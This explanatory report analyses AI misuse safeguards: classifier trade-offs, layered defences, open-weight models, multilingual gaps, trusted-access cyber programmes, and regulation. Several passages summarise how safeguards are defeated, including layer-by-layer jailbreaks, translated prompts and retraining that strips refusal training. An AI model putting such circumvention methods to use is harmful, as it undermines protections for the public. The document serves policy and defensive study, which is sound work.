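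A classifier can be worth using even if nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless. At $100 each, the 100,000 wrong blocks cost $10 million. The classifier pays for itself if each of the 99 harmful requests it blocks would otherwise have added more than about $100,000 of expected harm. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for an offensive poem, which is a good reason to use strict classifiers only for a few very dangerous subjects.

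Developers can change the balance between preventing misuse and allowing harmless requests by adjusting the safety margin they leave around forbidden subjects. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and acknowledges that a wider margin blocks more harmless requests. Vaccine researchers are more likely than most people to ask about subjects inside that margin, so they are more likely to have harmless requests blocked.

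Knowing who is sending a request can help more than a better classifier. The table shows the same classifier screening requests from different groups of users. In this hypothetical example, verified users with trusted access send nine million of the requests and none of the harmful ones, while accounts that monitoring has flagged as suspicious send 10,000 requests, 80 of them harmful.

| Whose requests the classifier screens | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are justified |
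|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | 99 of 100 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Everybody's except verified users' | 99 of 100 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Only those of suspicious accounts | 79 of 100 | about 100 | 44% |

Screening only suspicious accounts makes the blocks far more accurate but lets 21 harmful requests through. Exempting verified users lets no additional harmful requests through, as long as no attacker passes the identity check or steals a verified account. A developer could also combine the approaches by using a strict classifier for suspicious accounts and a more lenient one for everyone else. All of these approaches require the developer to know something about its users, which reduces their privacy.

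### How much layers add

Every safeguard misses something, so developers use several in sequence, where one can catch what another lets through. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. Suppose refusal training, a classifier on the request and a classifier on the answer each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of attacks (10% × 10% × 10%) get through all three.

Mistakes are often not independent. If two classifiers learned from the same examples, an attack unlike those examples would get past both. Suppose 5% of attacks exploit a weakness shared by all three layers. All of those get through, along with 0.1% of the remaining 95%. The total is about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as many as if the layers were independent.

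A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, since slightly more than 5% of attacks would still get through. Halving the shared weakness would cut the total to about 2.6%. So a new layer is most useful when it works differently from the existing ones. Timm and colleagues recommend combining classifiers that check text with monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal computations, since a disguise that gets past one may not get past the others.

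Even 5.1% is optimistic, because it assumes attackers choose their attacks at random. Someone who finds a shared weakness can use it every time and tell others. In 2025, FAR.AI tested a layered defence on requests about catastrophic harm. Conventional attacks never succeeded, but an attack designed to defeat the layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes about 700 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer notices and closes the account after ten attempts, that chance is only 1%. Account monitoring therefore adds valuable protection even if it never blocks an answer, though it helps less against an attacker who can easily open new accounts.

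### Models that anyone can download

Once somebody has downloaded a model, only the safeguards built into its weights remain, and most of these are easy to remove. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can remove refusal training cheaply. In the 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 100 training examples can undo unlearning.

The developer also can't repair a model that people have already downloaded. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Attackers with little skill succeeded in 98 to 100% of their attempts in every field, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked. FAR.AI notes in *Security Stress Test* that once somebody shares such a jailbreak, people can misuse the released model indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 international report that hosting websites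 can deter casual users by deleting a model, but that motivated people can still find copies.

Openness explains only part of the difference between models. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, when tested with public jailbreak prompts, the DeepSeek models complied 95 to 100% of the time and the American models 5 to 12%. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. Good refusal training on an open-weight model can evidently withstand public jailbreaks, although it is still easy to remove by retraining. A closed model with weak safeguards may be no harder to misuse than an open one. The UK institute's experts took about as long to break the less well-defended closed models as they did to break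 open-weight ones.

In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on cyberattacks. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations or trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. This result looks worse than FAR.AI's zeros, but unlike FAR.AI's test, the joint evaluation mainly measured ability. TechInformed notes that the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models in the comparison. Kimi K3 was also less capable than the strongest of those models. In 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average.

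### Removing the knowledge

For open-weight models, the most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text on biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine. The filtered models did as well as ordinary ones on general tasks but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The filtering withstood attempts to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). According to the University of Oxford (2025), this is equivalent to up to 25,000 scientific papers, and the method was over ten times as effective as earlier defences.

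This is much stronger than refusal training, because the attacker has to supply the knowledge instead of unlocking it. But an attacker who already has the relevant papers may be able to give them to the model along with a question, and the model can then use its general abilities to interpret them.

Newer evidence on specialised biological models is less encouraging. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute assessed filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins. It found that filtering was effective and mostly removed only what it was supposed to, but might not last if somebody retrained the model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them, and warns that general chatbots can help people remove the safeguards. An attacker who once needed a machine learning expert might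 now need only a capable coding assistant, so safeguards that depend on retraining being difficult will weaken as those assistants improve.

Filtering also works only where dangerous knowledge is a fairly separate subject. Bengio and colleagues say that it seems to limit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. In cybersecurity, finding and repairing a flaw takes largely the same skills as exploiting one, so a developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program.

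### Where safeguards help most

Safeguards already protect well against people who aren't trying hard to defeat them. Bengio and colleagues describe filters on requests and answers as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks still get past them. The best closed models also seriously hinder novices seeking help with a biological weapon. Developers have invested most in safeguards in this area, which has comparatively few harmless uses, and an expert now needs hours instead of minutes to get past them.

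Against skilled attackers, the same safeguards mostly cause delay and force people to make attempts that account monitoring might notice. They protect much less against cyberattacks, because many harmless requests look like harmful ones and an attacker can switch to a weaker model. They do very little against phishing and disinformation, where the request itself may be ordinary. The 2025 update reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. A company's classifier can't stop a model that runs on the offender's own computer, and filtering the training data of future models doesn't remove the ones already released.

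Delaying access to a dangerous ability can still be valuable because it gives hospitals time to improve their backups and software companies time to repair their products. The UK AI Security Institute calls the period before such an ability becomes cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer". Its length depends on how quickly less protected models catch up. In 2026 the institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

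## How does unequal access affect safety?

A delay before a dangerous ability spreads helps only the people who can use the time. In 2026, AI companies gave their strongest security tools to a limited set of organisations while others waited. This lends some support to the broader claim that no AI architecture can be safe while access to AI is unequal.

Unequal access can mean that some people can't use a capable model, or that its safeguards work less well for some groups or in some languages. Either could reduce safety. Defenders without strong AI may face attackers who have it. People who can't use a model with safeguards may use one without them. A few companies or governments may also gain control over everyone who depends on them for AI.

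### Weaker protection by language and group

Developers have trained and tested safeguards mostly in English, so a model may not recognise a harmful request in Swahili. This leaves Swahili speakers with less protection and helps attackers elsewhere, who can translate their requests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training text raised their success rate against a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

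Newer models have mostly closed this gap. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in ten languages. They judged 24.5% of answers unsafe in languages with little training text, such as Bengali and Javanese, and 22.2% in languages with plenty, such as English and Chinese. The difference could be due to chance. A few models still had a wide gap, up to 17 percentage points for the small open-weight model Llama 3.1-8B. Closing the gap doesn't necessarily make models safe, since more than a fifth of the answers were unsafe in both groups of languages.

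Safety guardrails are sometimes weakest in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and 22 failed most often in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The pattern seems to depend on how each company trains its models, so companies can probably correct it.

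Both tests used the same public set of prompts, which developers may have trained on, so new attacks might reveal larger gaps. A translated jailbreak may also fail for reasons unrelated to safety training. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, on national security, models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. When the researchers removed the jailbreak wording and asked directly, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones.

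Government AI institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest gap, with safety in other languages within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. In Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, among others, models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

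The gap is wider for the classifiers that moderate what people write. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on messages that look alike but serve different purposes, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used in solidarity. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. At that level, a classifier that catches 80% of the hateful messages also blocks about 80% of the harmless lookalikes. Making it less strict would block fewer of Arabic speakers' harmless messages but expose them to more abuse.

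More data may not be enough to fix this. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers labelled African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other English, even though English has the most training data of any language. They blame systems that judge a message by its words instead of by what it does, but they have not yet tested whether the second approach would treat languages more equally.

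In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro make the stronger claim that safety is impossible while anti-Blackness remains unaddressed. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought treats the wealthy white man as if he represented all humanity. On this view, the people who define AI safety decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

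This shows what researchers pay attention to, but not how well safeguards work. Whether Silva's claim is true depends on what "safe" means. A system that resists jailbreaks but mistreats Black users is unsafe if safety means doing no unacceptable harm in its setting, but it could count as safe if safety only means not helping to build weapons. Most developers' safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangers they test for, use something close to the narrower meaning. Silva found only two, from NVIDIA and Cohere, that cover discrimination.

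### Defenders without strong AI

Criminals could steal or build a model that is good at finding software flaws, or download an open-weight one. An organisation without a comparable model would then find the flaws in its software later than the criminals, and might learn of them only when an attack succeeds.

The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. According to Anthropic, experts checked 1,752 that the model had rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as it had estimated. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000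 verified flaws between April and July. People without the model would have found some of these eventually, but probably not so many in four months.

These figures come from the company that sells the model, and they count flaws rather than attacks prevented. Still, they suggest that an organisation without such a model is at a real disadvantage.

Shared software reduces the disadvantage. If one partner finds a flaw in an operating system and the maker repairs it, every hospital that installs the update benefits, including those outside Glasswing. But flaws in software that a hospital wrote itself, or in how it connected its machines, stay hidden until someone looks for them there.

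Security updates can also expose people who are slow to install them, because attackers learn where to look once a flaw is announced. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. An organisation that takes a month to install updates would have little protection against an attacker with a similar tool.

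Access to the model alone wouldn't solve this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the bottleneck is checking, reporting and repairing flaws, now that finding them has become easy. A small water company with no security staff might receive a list of 500 flaws and be unable to repair any.

### Turning to unguarded models

When a company turns people away from a model with strong safeguards, some of them may use a model with weaker ones instead. The company then can't monitor or safeguard their use of the other model.

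OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced security requests, such as asking for ways around a login check. The company's public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, which gives security researchers good reason to look for other models. Open-weight models are an obvious alternative, since FAR.AI's attackers got past the safeguards of one in nearly every attempt.

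Denying people access to a model prevents only the harm they can't do with the best available substitute. Suppose a company turns away 1,000 people who say they are security researchers, five of whom are criminals. All five criminals switch to an open-weight model, 300 of the honest researchers do the same, and 695 go without. If the open-weight model is as good as the one they lost, the company has prevented no crime and has deprived 695 defenders of help. If the criminals can do only half as much damage with the open-weight model, the company has prevented the other half.

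This is the least well documented of the four mechanisms. Lawyers and executives advise companies to keep an open-weight model in reserve, but the published evidence doesn't show how many people switch after a refusal or how many of them then cause harm.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Companies may build products, and later whole production lines, around a foreign model because it is the best one available. Replacing it takes time, so the supplier can demand something in return for continued access. The supplier's government can do the same if it has power over the supplier. The possibility of losing access is enough to influence customers, even if no one is cut off.

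In July 2026 the Hindustan Times published an editorial from The Economist that applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It notes that the US has already used its allies' military dependence as a bargaining tool, and that China has done the same with its rare earth exports. It expects both countries to restrict AI for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety. In the editorial, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, asks whether a country's factories would still run if it lost American models and data centres.

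In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most advanced models. The interruption lasted only weeks, too short to show the effects of lasting dependence, but it proved that a government could cut off a foreign company's access to AI without notice.

Whether this counts as a safety problem depends on how safety is defined. Krueger's argument implies that a more obedient model can even increase dependence on its supplier. A factory or hospital that stops working because a supplier withdraws a model is unsafe in the ordinary sense.

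### The case for limiting access

Giving everyone equal access to a dangerous ability means giving it to attackers too. If people could use a model to learn how to make a virus spread more easily, giving everyone equal access to the model would multiply the number of people able to start an epidemic. Equal access can therefore conflict with preventing misuse, and making access fairer does not resolve the conflict.

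The number of users matters even when nearly all of them are honest, because any of them might lose a password or employ a thief. Suppose each organisation with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it to an attacker. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%. With 200,000, the expected number of leaks is 200. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, so 200,000 isn't an extreme figure.

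The benefits of wider access don't grow as fast as the risk of stolen accounts. Anthropic chose its early partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Attacks on the next thousand organisations would probably do less harm on average, but their accounts could be just as useful to a thief. This is a reason to start with a small group and widen it only as safeguards improve.

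Anthropic used a similar argument when it kept Mythos from the public. It wrote in June that it had not built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking skills, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The argument for limits would therefore stop applying once those models arrived, because restrictions would then mostly affect people who obey them.

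### Trusted access as a compromise

By checking users' identity and purpose, trusted access tries to arm defenders before attackers, which makes access unequal on purpose.

*Differential access*, a scheme that dates from 2025, applies this idea to cybersecurity. A developer first assesses what a model can do for defenders and for attackers, then decides what it wants to achieve, such as fewer flaws in widely used software. It then rates possible users by how securely they could handle the model and by how much other people depend on them. The result is one of three approaches:

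- **Promote access.** For abilities that add little danger, the developer offers the model to everyone and may pay or train important defenders to use it.
- **Manage access.** For abilities of medium risk, the developer checks who its users are and gives them different permissions.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous abilities, the developer admits only a few users, under close supervision.

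Even the strictest approach is meant to give some defenders an advantage, because refusing everyone would leave defenders exposed to attackers who get similar tools elsewhere. According to the proposal, the middle approach is complicated to run and may slow adoption.

The hardest case is an organisation that many people depend on but that can't handle a dangerous model securely, such as a small hospital. One option in the scheme is to offer these organisations a service instead of the model. The model's owner, which might be a government, uses it to run test attacks on organisations that ask for them, then gives each one a report of its weaknesses.

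Anthropic adopted a similar approach in August 2026. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give customers only a patch or an alert. Customers can't ask the model for an exploit because the products don't let them prompt it. This avoids much of the conflict between equal access and preventing misuse, but only for tasks that someone has turned into a product.

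### Whom the companies admit

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners given access to its Mythos model included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. The Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the June group included a small number of Indian organisations whose names were not made public.

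The same model also reached the public in June as Claude Fable 5, a more guarded version that passed risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which was for vetted users, had fewer safeguards. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with published rules, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets them out. OpenAI's comparable programme, Daybreak, grew out of a scheme that started in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

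| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity check, secure login |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Evidence of security work; at most 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Review together with the US government; at most 25 users |
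| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Identity check; individuals need a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger checks |

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for evidence that an established firm can supply more easily than a new one. A testing firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team tier can show a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion favours organisations that already have influence.

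Independent researchers can now apply only for the lower tiers, although in August OpenAI still offered Red access to approved individuals as well as organisations. In OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests that month, GPT-5.6 Sol with the settings for Blue access completed 2.0% of the requests, barely more than the public version, while a specialised model available only through Red access completed 95.0%. OpenAI deliberately focused the test on the riskiest work, so Blue access may help much more with everyday defence. Unless the gap has narrowed since, most people who look for serious flaws on their own now get almost none of the advantage that a company with Red access gets.

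Neither company's scheme helps biologists. Anthropic states that its programme changes only cybersecurity safeguards, so a vaccine researcher faces the same biology filters as everyone else.

Some public authorities also lacked access. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The June order made the wait longer. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the preview version while ENISA was cut off.

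The UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, did not get Mythos 5.1 either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the company had not explained why. The British government says the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same season. Excluding a tester, unlike excluding a customer, deprives the public of an independent check on the model.

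The companies decide whom to admit, and the US government now has a say in Anthropic's highest tier. An organisation that Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic decides that application too. Critics of Glasswing object that a private company chose who could prepare for a new kind of attack, without agreed criteria or any duty to answer for its choices. The October rules partly meet the objection about criteria, which applicants can now read, but not the one about accountability.

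### How governments responded in 2026

In India, the June order made a long-term ambition urgent. Many Indian companies had built products on American and Chinese models, whichever were best or cheapest. Thomas Vallianeth, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Business Standard that "model access is now a supply-chain risk". He suggested buying models from several regions, running small or open-weight models on Indian computers, and signing contracts that account for political disruption.

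Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, wants critical sectors to have a domestic fallback. Mozammil Ahmad, a lawyer, sees an opportunity if Washington and Beijing both restrict their models, because customers may then value a neutral country they can rely on.

The editorial in the Hindustan Times is sceptical that other countries can build rivals to the leading American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. It recommends local data centres, where a country could run open-weight models if it lost access to better ones. Getting a grid connection for a new data centre takes about three years in India and Britain, compared with two in the United States, so a country would need to start building before it lost access.

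*China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed a different solution at their June summit in France. They talked about giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, which would apply trusted access to whole countries. This might have shortened ENISA's wait, but whether a country qualified could depend on its alliances as much as on how securely it handles a model. A reliable hospital in a country that didn't qualify would have less access than a careless company in one that did.

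As the summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, made a competing offer, inviting all countries to join a global organisation for AI cooperation. Stan describes cheap or free Chinese models as part of the appeal. For a developing country that can't get Mythos, these models would help with ordinary work and some kinds of defence. The offer could also move users to models with weaker safeguards, which British and American testers found in Kimi K3.

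The offer may not last. Business Standard, citing Reuters, reported that Chinese authorities had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting overseas access to future models but had not made a decision. If they did restrict access, a country that relied on new Chinese models would be in a similar position to one that relied on American ones. It would at least keep any open-weight models it had already downloaded, because no government could withdraw them, but this also makes such models hard to control after misuse.

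### Which capabilities to share widely

Unequal access raises risk when it limits abilities that defenders everywhere need to use themselves and that add little to what an attacker can already do, such as translation, ordinary programming and general medical information. Keeping these from a country makes its people more dependent and may push them towards models with weaker safeguards, while preventing hardly any serious harm.

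The case for equality is even clearer for the quality of safeguards. Better detection of abuse in Arabic, for example, does not help attackers, so unequal protection causes harm with no offsetting benefit.

The ability to find and repair software flaws should also spread widely, since every organisation has its own systems to defend. The safest approach is probably to give most organisations patches and alerts, and direct access to those who can handle it. Restricting the ability to write working exploits, by contrast, lowers risk as long as attackers have no equivalent and defenders use the time to repair their systems. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, so a restriction that is sensible now may do more harm than good later the same year.

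Limiting who can get AI help with making a virus more dangerous lowers risk for much longer than limiting help with exploiting software flaws. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but nobody can immunize a whole population that quickly. Few defenders need help with making viruses more dangerous, and giving it to hospital staff doesn't make a hospital safer. Access should depend on a laboratory's purpose and security, not its location, since a careful vaccine team in Nairobi poses no more danger than one in Boston.

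Even the most dangerous models should be open to testing by a few qualified public institutes. Giving these institutes access adds little risk of misuse, and they may find a weakness that the developer missed. Shutting them out raises the risk for everyone, including people who were never meant to use the model.

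## What do law and engineering each need from the other?

Companies often leave out safeguards that already exist, as FAR.AI's tests showed. Cost is one likely reason. A safeguard uses computing power and staff time, turns away some paying customers, and mostly protects people other than the company that pays for it.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sets out a simple model of this problem in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He calls an AI system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want, so that they keep control of whatever it earns. He calls it efficient if it is as cheap and effective as any other system for the same job. If engineers can build systems that are both safe and efficient, the most serious dangers are gone however badly society coordinates. If safe systems cost more, competition favours unsafe ones, and somebody has to stop people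 from using them.

Suppose a safe system does a job for $100. If the cheapest unsafe system does it for $90, the safe one is 90% efficient, and a company saves $10 per job by giving up safety. If the unsafe system costs only $10, the safe one is 10% efficient and the saving is $90. A rule removes the temptation when

*q* × *F* > *c*

where *c* is the saving, *q* is the chance that a regulator catches the company, and *F* is the penalty per job.

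| Cost of the unsafe system | Saving per job | Smallest deterrent penalty if the regulator catches 1 in 5 | If it catches 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| $10 | $90 | $450 | $180 |

Engineers can help the regulator by making safe systems cheaper, which lowers *c*, and by inventing better tests, which raises *q*. Legislators set the penalty *F*, but raising it above what the company can pay has little effect.

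The gap matters more over time because people reinvest what they earn. Suppose 1% of all investment is in unsafe AI, and the rest earns 5% a year. If unsafe AI earns a tenth more (5.5%), its share after 20 years is still only about 1.1%. If it earns ten times as much (50%), its share is about 26% after ten years and 93% after 20. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 in a decade.

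He is fairly optimistic that society could cope if safe AI were only 10% less efficient than unsafe AI, but he doubts that it could cope with a tenfold difference. Society might manage a small gap if many researchers prefer to work on projects they believe in, or if the most productive countries regulate without waiting for a treaty. Blocking unsafe systems that are many times more efficient would take far stronger international cooperation. So he would rather see engineers raise the efficiency of safe AI from 10% to 90% than from 1% to 10%, and he doesn't think they need to reach 100%. If progress were extremely fast, which he considers unlikely, the first developer might get far ahead of everyone else within weeks and could get by with a much less efficient system.

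The competitive pressure in this model resembles what people in the industry describe. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* discusses the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In their reading of his account, a company can recognise the danger of moving too fast and still decide not to slow down, because a competitor won't.

### One careful developer is not enough

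Christiano's model treats unsafe AI as a growing share of the economy. It fits an AI that diverts money from its users better than one that could cause a catastrophe by itself, because a single system capable of enormous harm is dangerous even if unsafe AI's share is small. Christiano acknowledges that many unsafe systems may not fit the model.

In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight supposes that AI is dangerous by default, but that a careful person can make it safe. The careful person builds a harmless AI. Somebody sloppier sees how useful it is, builds another without solving the safety problem, and everybody dies. Knowing how to build a safe AI therefore doesn't remove the need to stop people from building unsafe ones, and the obvious ways of stopping them are regulation, secrecy, limits on hardware and surveillance.

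The first AI could in principle guard against later ones, but many methods for making an AI safe would also make it a poor guardian. An AI that can only answer questions can't intervene, one confined to a sandbox can't stop another AI from stealing launch codes, and a more capable AI will outwit one with limited abilities. Dynomight concludes that a guardian would have to prevent anyone else from building AI, keep a permanent lead, or lose no effectiveness by being safe, which Christiano would call being 100% efficient.

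A modest rule that applies to every AI developer can reduce overall risk more than perfect safety at one company. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of releasing a catastrophically dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls to about 17%. If a rule halves the risk at all 20, it falls to about 10%.

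A developer that finds a cheap way to be safe could also publish it, and the other 19 might adopt it. This is engineering's best answer to the second system problem, and it depends on the method being cheap. FAR.AI's results suggest that publication alone is not enough, since some companies had left known weaknesses unfixed.

Rules don't reach everybody either. A reader who commented on Dynomight's essay argues that restrictions mostly burden ethical developers while others evade them, so the remaining developers are worse on average. This is a problem for rules that are hard to enforce, but less so for rules on the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, because those companies are easier to find.

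### What belt laws did

Seat belts are a useful comparison because researchers have measured both the device and the law. NHTSA's *Seat Belts and Child Restraints*, from the US road-safety agency, reports that lap and shoulder belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by 45%. If wearers and non-wearers have equally dangerous crashes, then

fall in deaths = share of people who wear a belt × 45%

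At 14% use, belts cut deaths by about 6%, and at 90% use by about 41%. The belt is the same in both cases.

These are roughly the American rates before belt laws and today. New cars had lap belts from 1964, but by 1984 only 14% of people used them, according to the National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. In 2022, NHTSA observed 91.6% of drivers and front-seat passengers wearing belts in daytime.

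Persuasion had done little to increase seat belt use. In the late 1970s, a car industry group spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan, and use rose by four or five percentage points. Laws did much more. Australia's raised use from just over 20% to about 75%. New York passed the first American law for adults in 1984, 31 states had acted by 1987, and national use reached 42%. States with new laws gained more than 30 points on average, though some of the gain often disappeared within a year. Most of these laws were secondary, meaning the police could not stop a driver just for being unbelted. In Elmira, New York, a highly visible enforcement campaign raised use from 49% to 77%.

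Deaths fell by less than the roughly 13% that the simple formula predicts for a rise in belt use from 14% to 42%. Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, found that primary laws, which let the police stop drivers for being unbelted, are associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. For secondary laws, the effect was smaller and depended on the statistical model. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use saves lives, but significantly fewer than NHTSA assumed. They found no significant support for the theory that belted drivers compensate by driving more dangerously.

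A likelier explanation is that people who refuse to wear belts have worse crashes. In 2021, half of the people killed in passenger vehicles whose belt use was known were unbelted. If the 8% or so who go without belts had crashes like everyone else's, they would account for only about 14% of the deaths. Even allowing for lower belt use at night, this suggests that careful drivers were the first to comply with the law. An AI rule could have the same weakness if the companies that comply most readily were already careful.

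Engineers also tried to get drivers to wear seat belts without a law requiring them to. Some 1974 cars would not start until the driver fastened the belt, and belt use in them reached 60% or more. People disliked these interlocks so much that Congress repealed the rule requiring them the same year. A technical measure that enforces itself still needs public consent, and AI safeguards that block many harmless requests could lose it.

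After 1984, the main force behind state seat belt laws was a lobbying group that carmakers funded. The industry had a reason to support making its customers wear belts, because federal policy would exempt carmakers from installing automatic restraints, such as air bags, if belt laws covered two-thirds of the population.

AI safeguards are like seat belts in that they help only where people use them, but partial use may achieve much less with AI. Because being unbelted doesn't make a crash more likely, 90% seat belt use gives 90% of the benefit. Attackers seek out unguarded models, so excellent safeguards on nine of ten equally capable models may prevent almost nothing.

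Seat belts also mainly protect the wearer, whereas an AI safeguard against misuse mainly protects strangers. This strengthens the case for a legal duty, since self-interest gives people less reason to adopt the safeguard. Seat belts hardly changed over the decades they took to become normal, but an AI rule may concern a model that its maker replaces within months.

Finally, nobody has a figure for AI safeguards like the 45% for seat belts. Researchers can count how many attacks get past a safeguard, but that count doesn't measure how many deaths or thefts the safeguard prevents. An inspector also can't tell whether a chatbot has a good classifier as easily as a police officer can see a seat belt.

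### Defences outside the model

Some models will always lack safeguards, so society also needs defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Email scanners, for example, can check whether a message comes from the sender it names and open an attachment in a sandbox to see what it does. Neither check depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

Installing security updates faster works in a similar way. Suppose an unrepaired flaw gives attackers a 1% chance per day of breaking into an organisation. If the organisation takes 30 days to install the update, its total risk is about 26%. If it takes three days, the risk is about 3%. If AI doubles the daily chance to 2%, the slow organisation's risk rises to about 45% and the fast one's to about 6%, which is still much lower than the slow one's risk before attackers had AI.

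A buyer can evade DNA order screening by splitting an order among several companies or finding one that doesn't screen. The second system problem therefore applies to DNA suppliers too. So does Christiano's model, since a supplier that screens pays for staff and loses some customers. A law that binds every supplier addresses both problems. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, place screening under prevention, alongside laboratory regulation and controls on biological AI tools. They give separate chapters to detecting outbreaks, responding to them, and tracing who caused them, which they treat as a deterrent.

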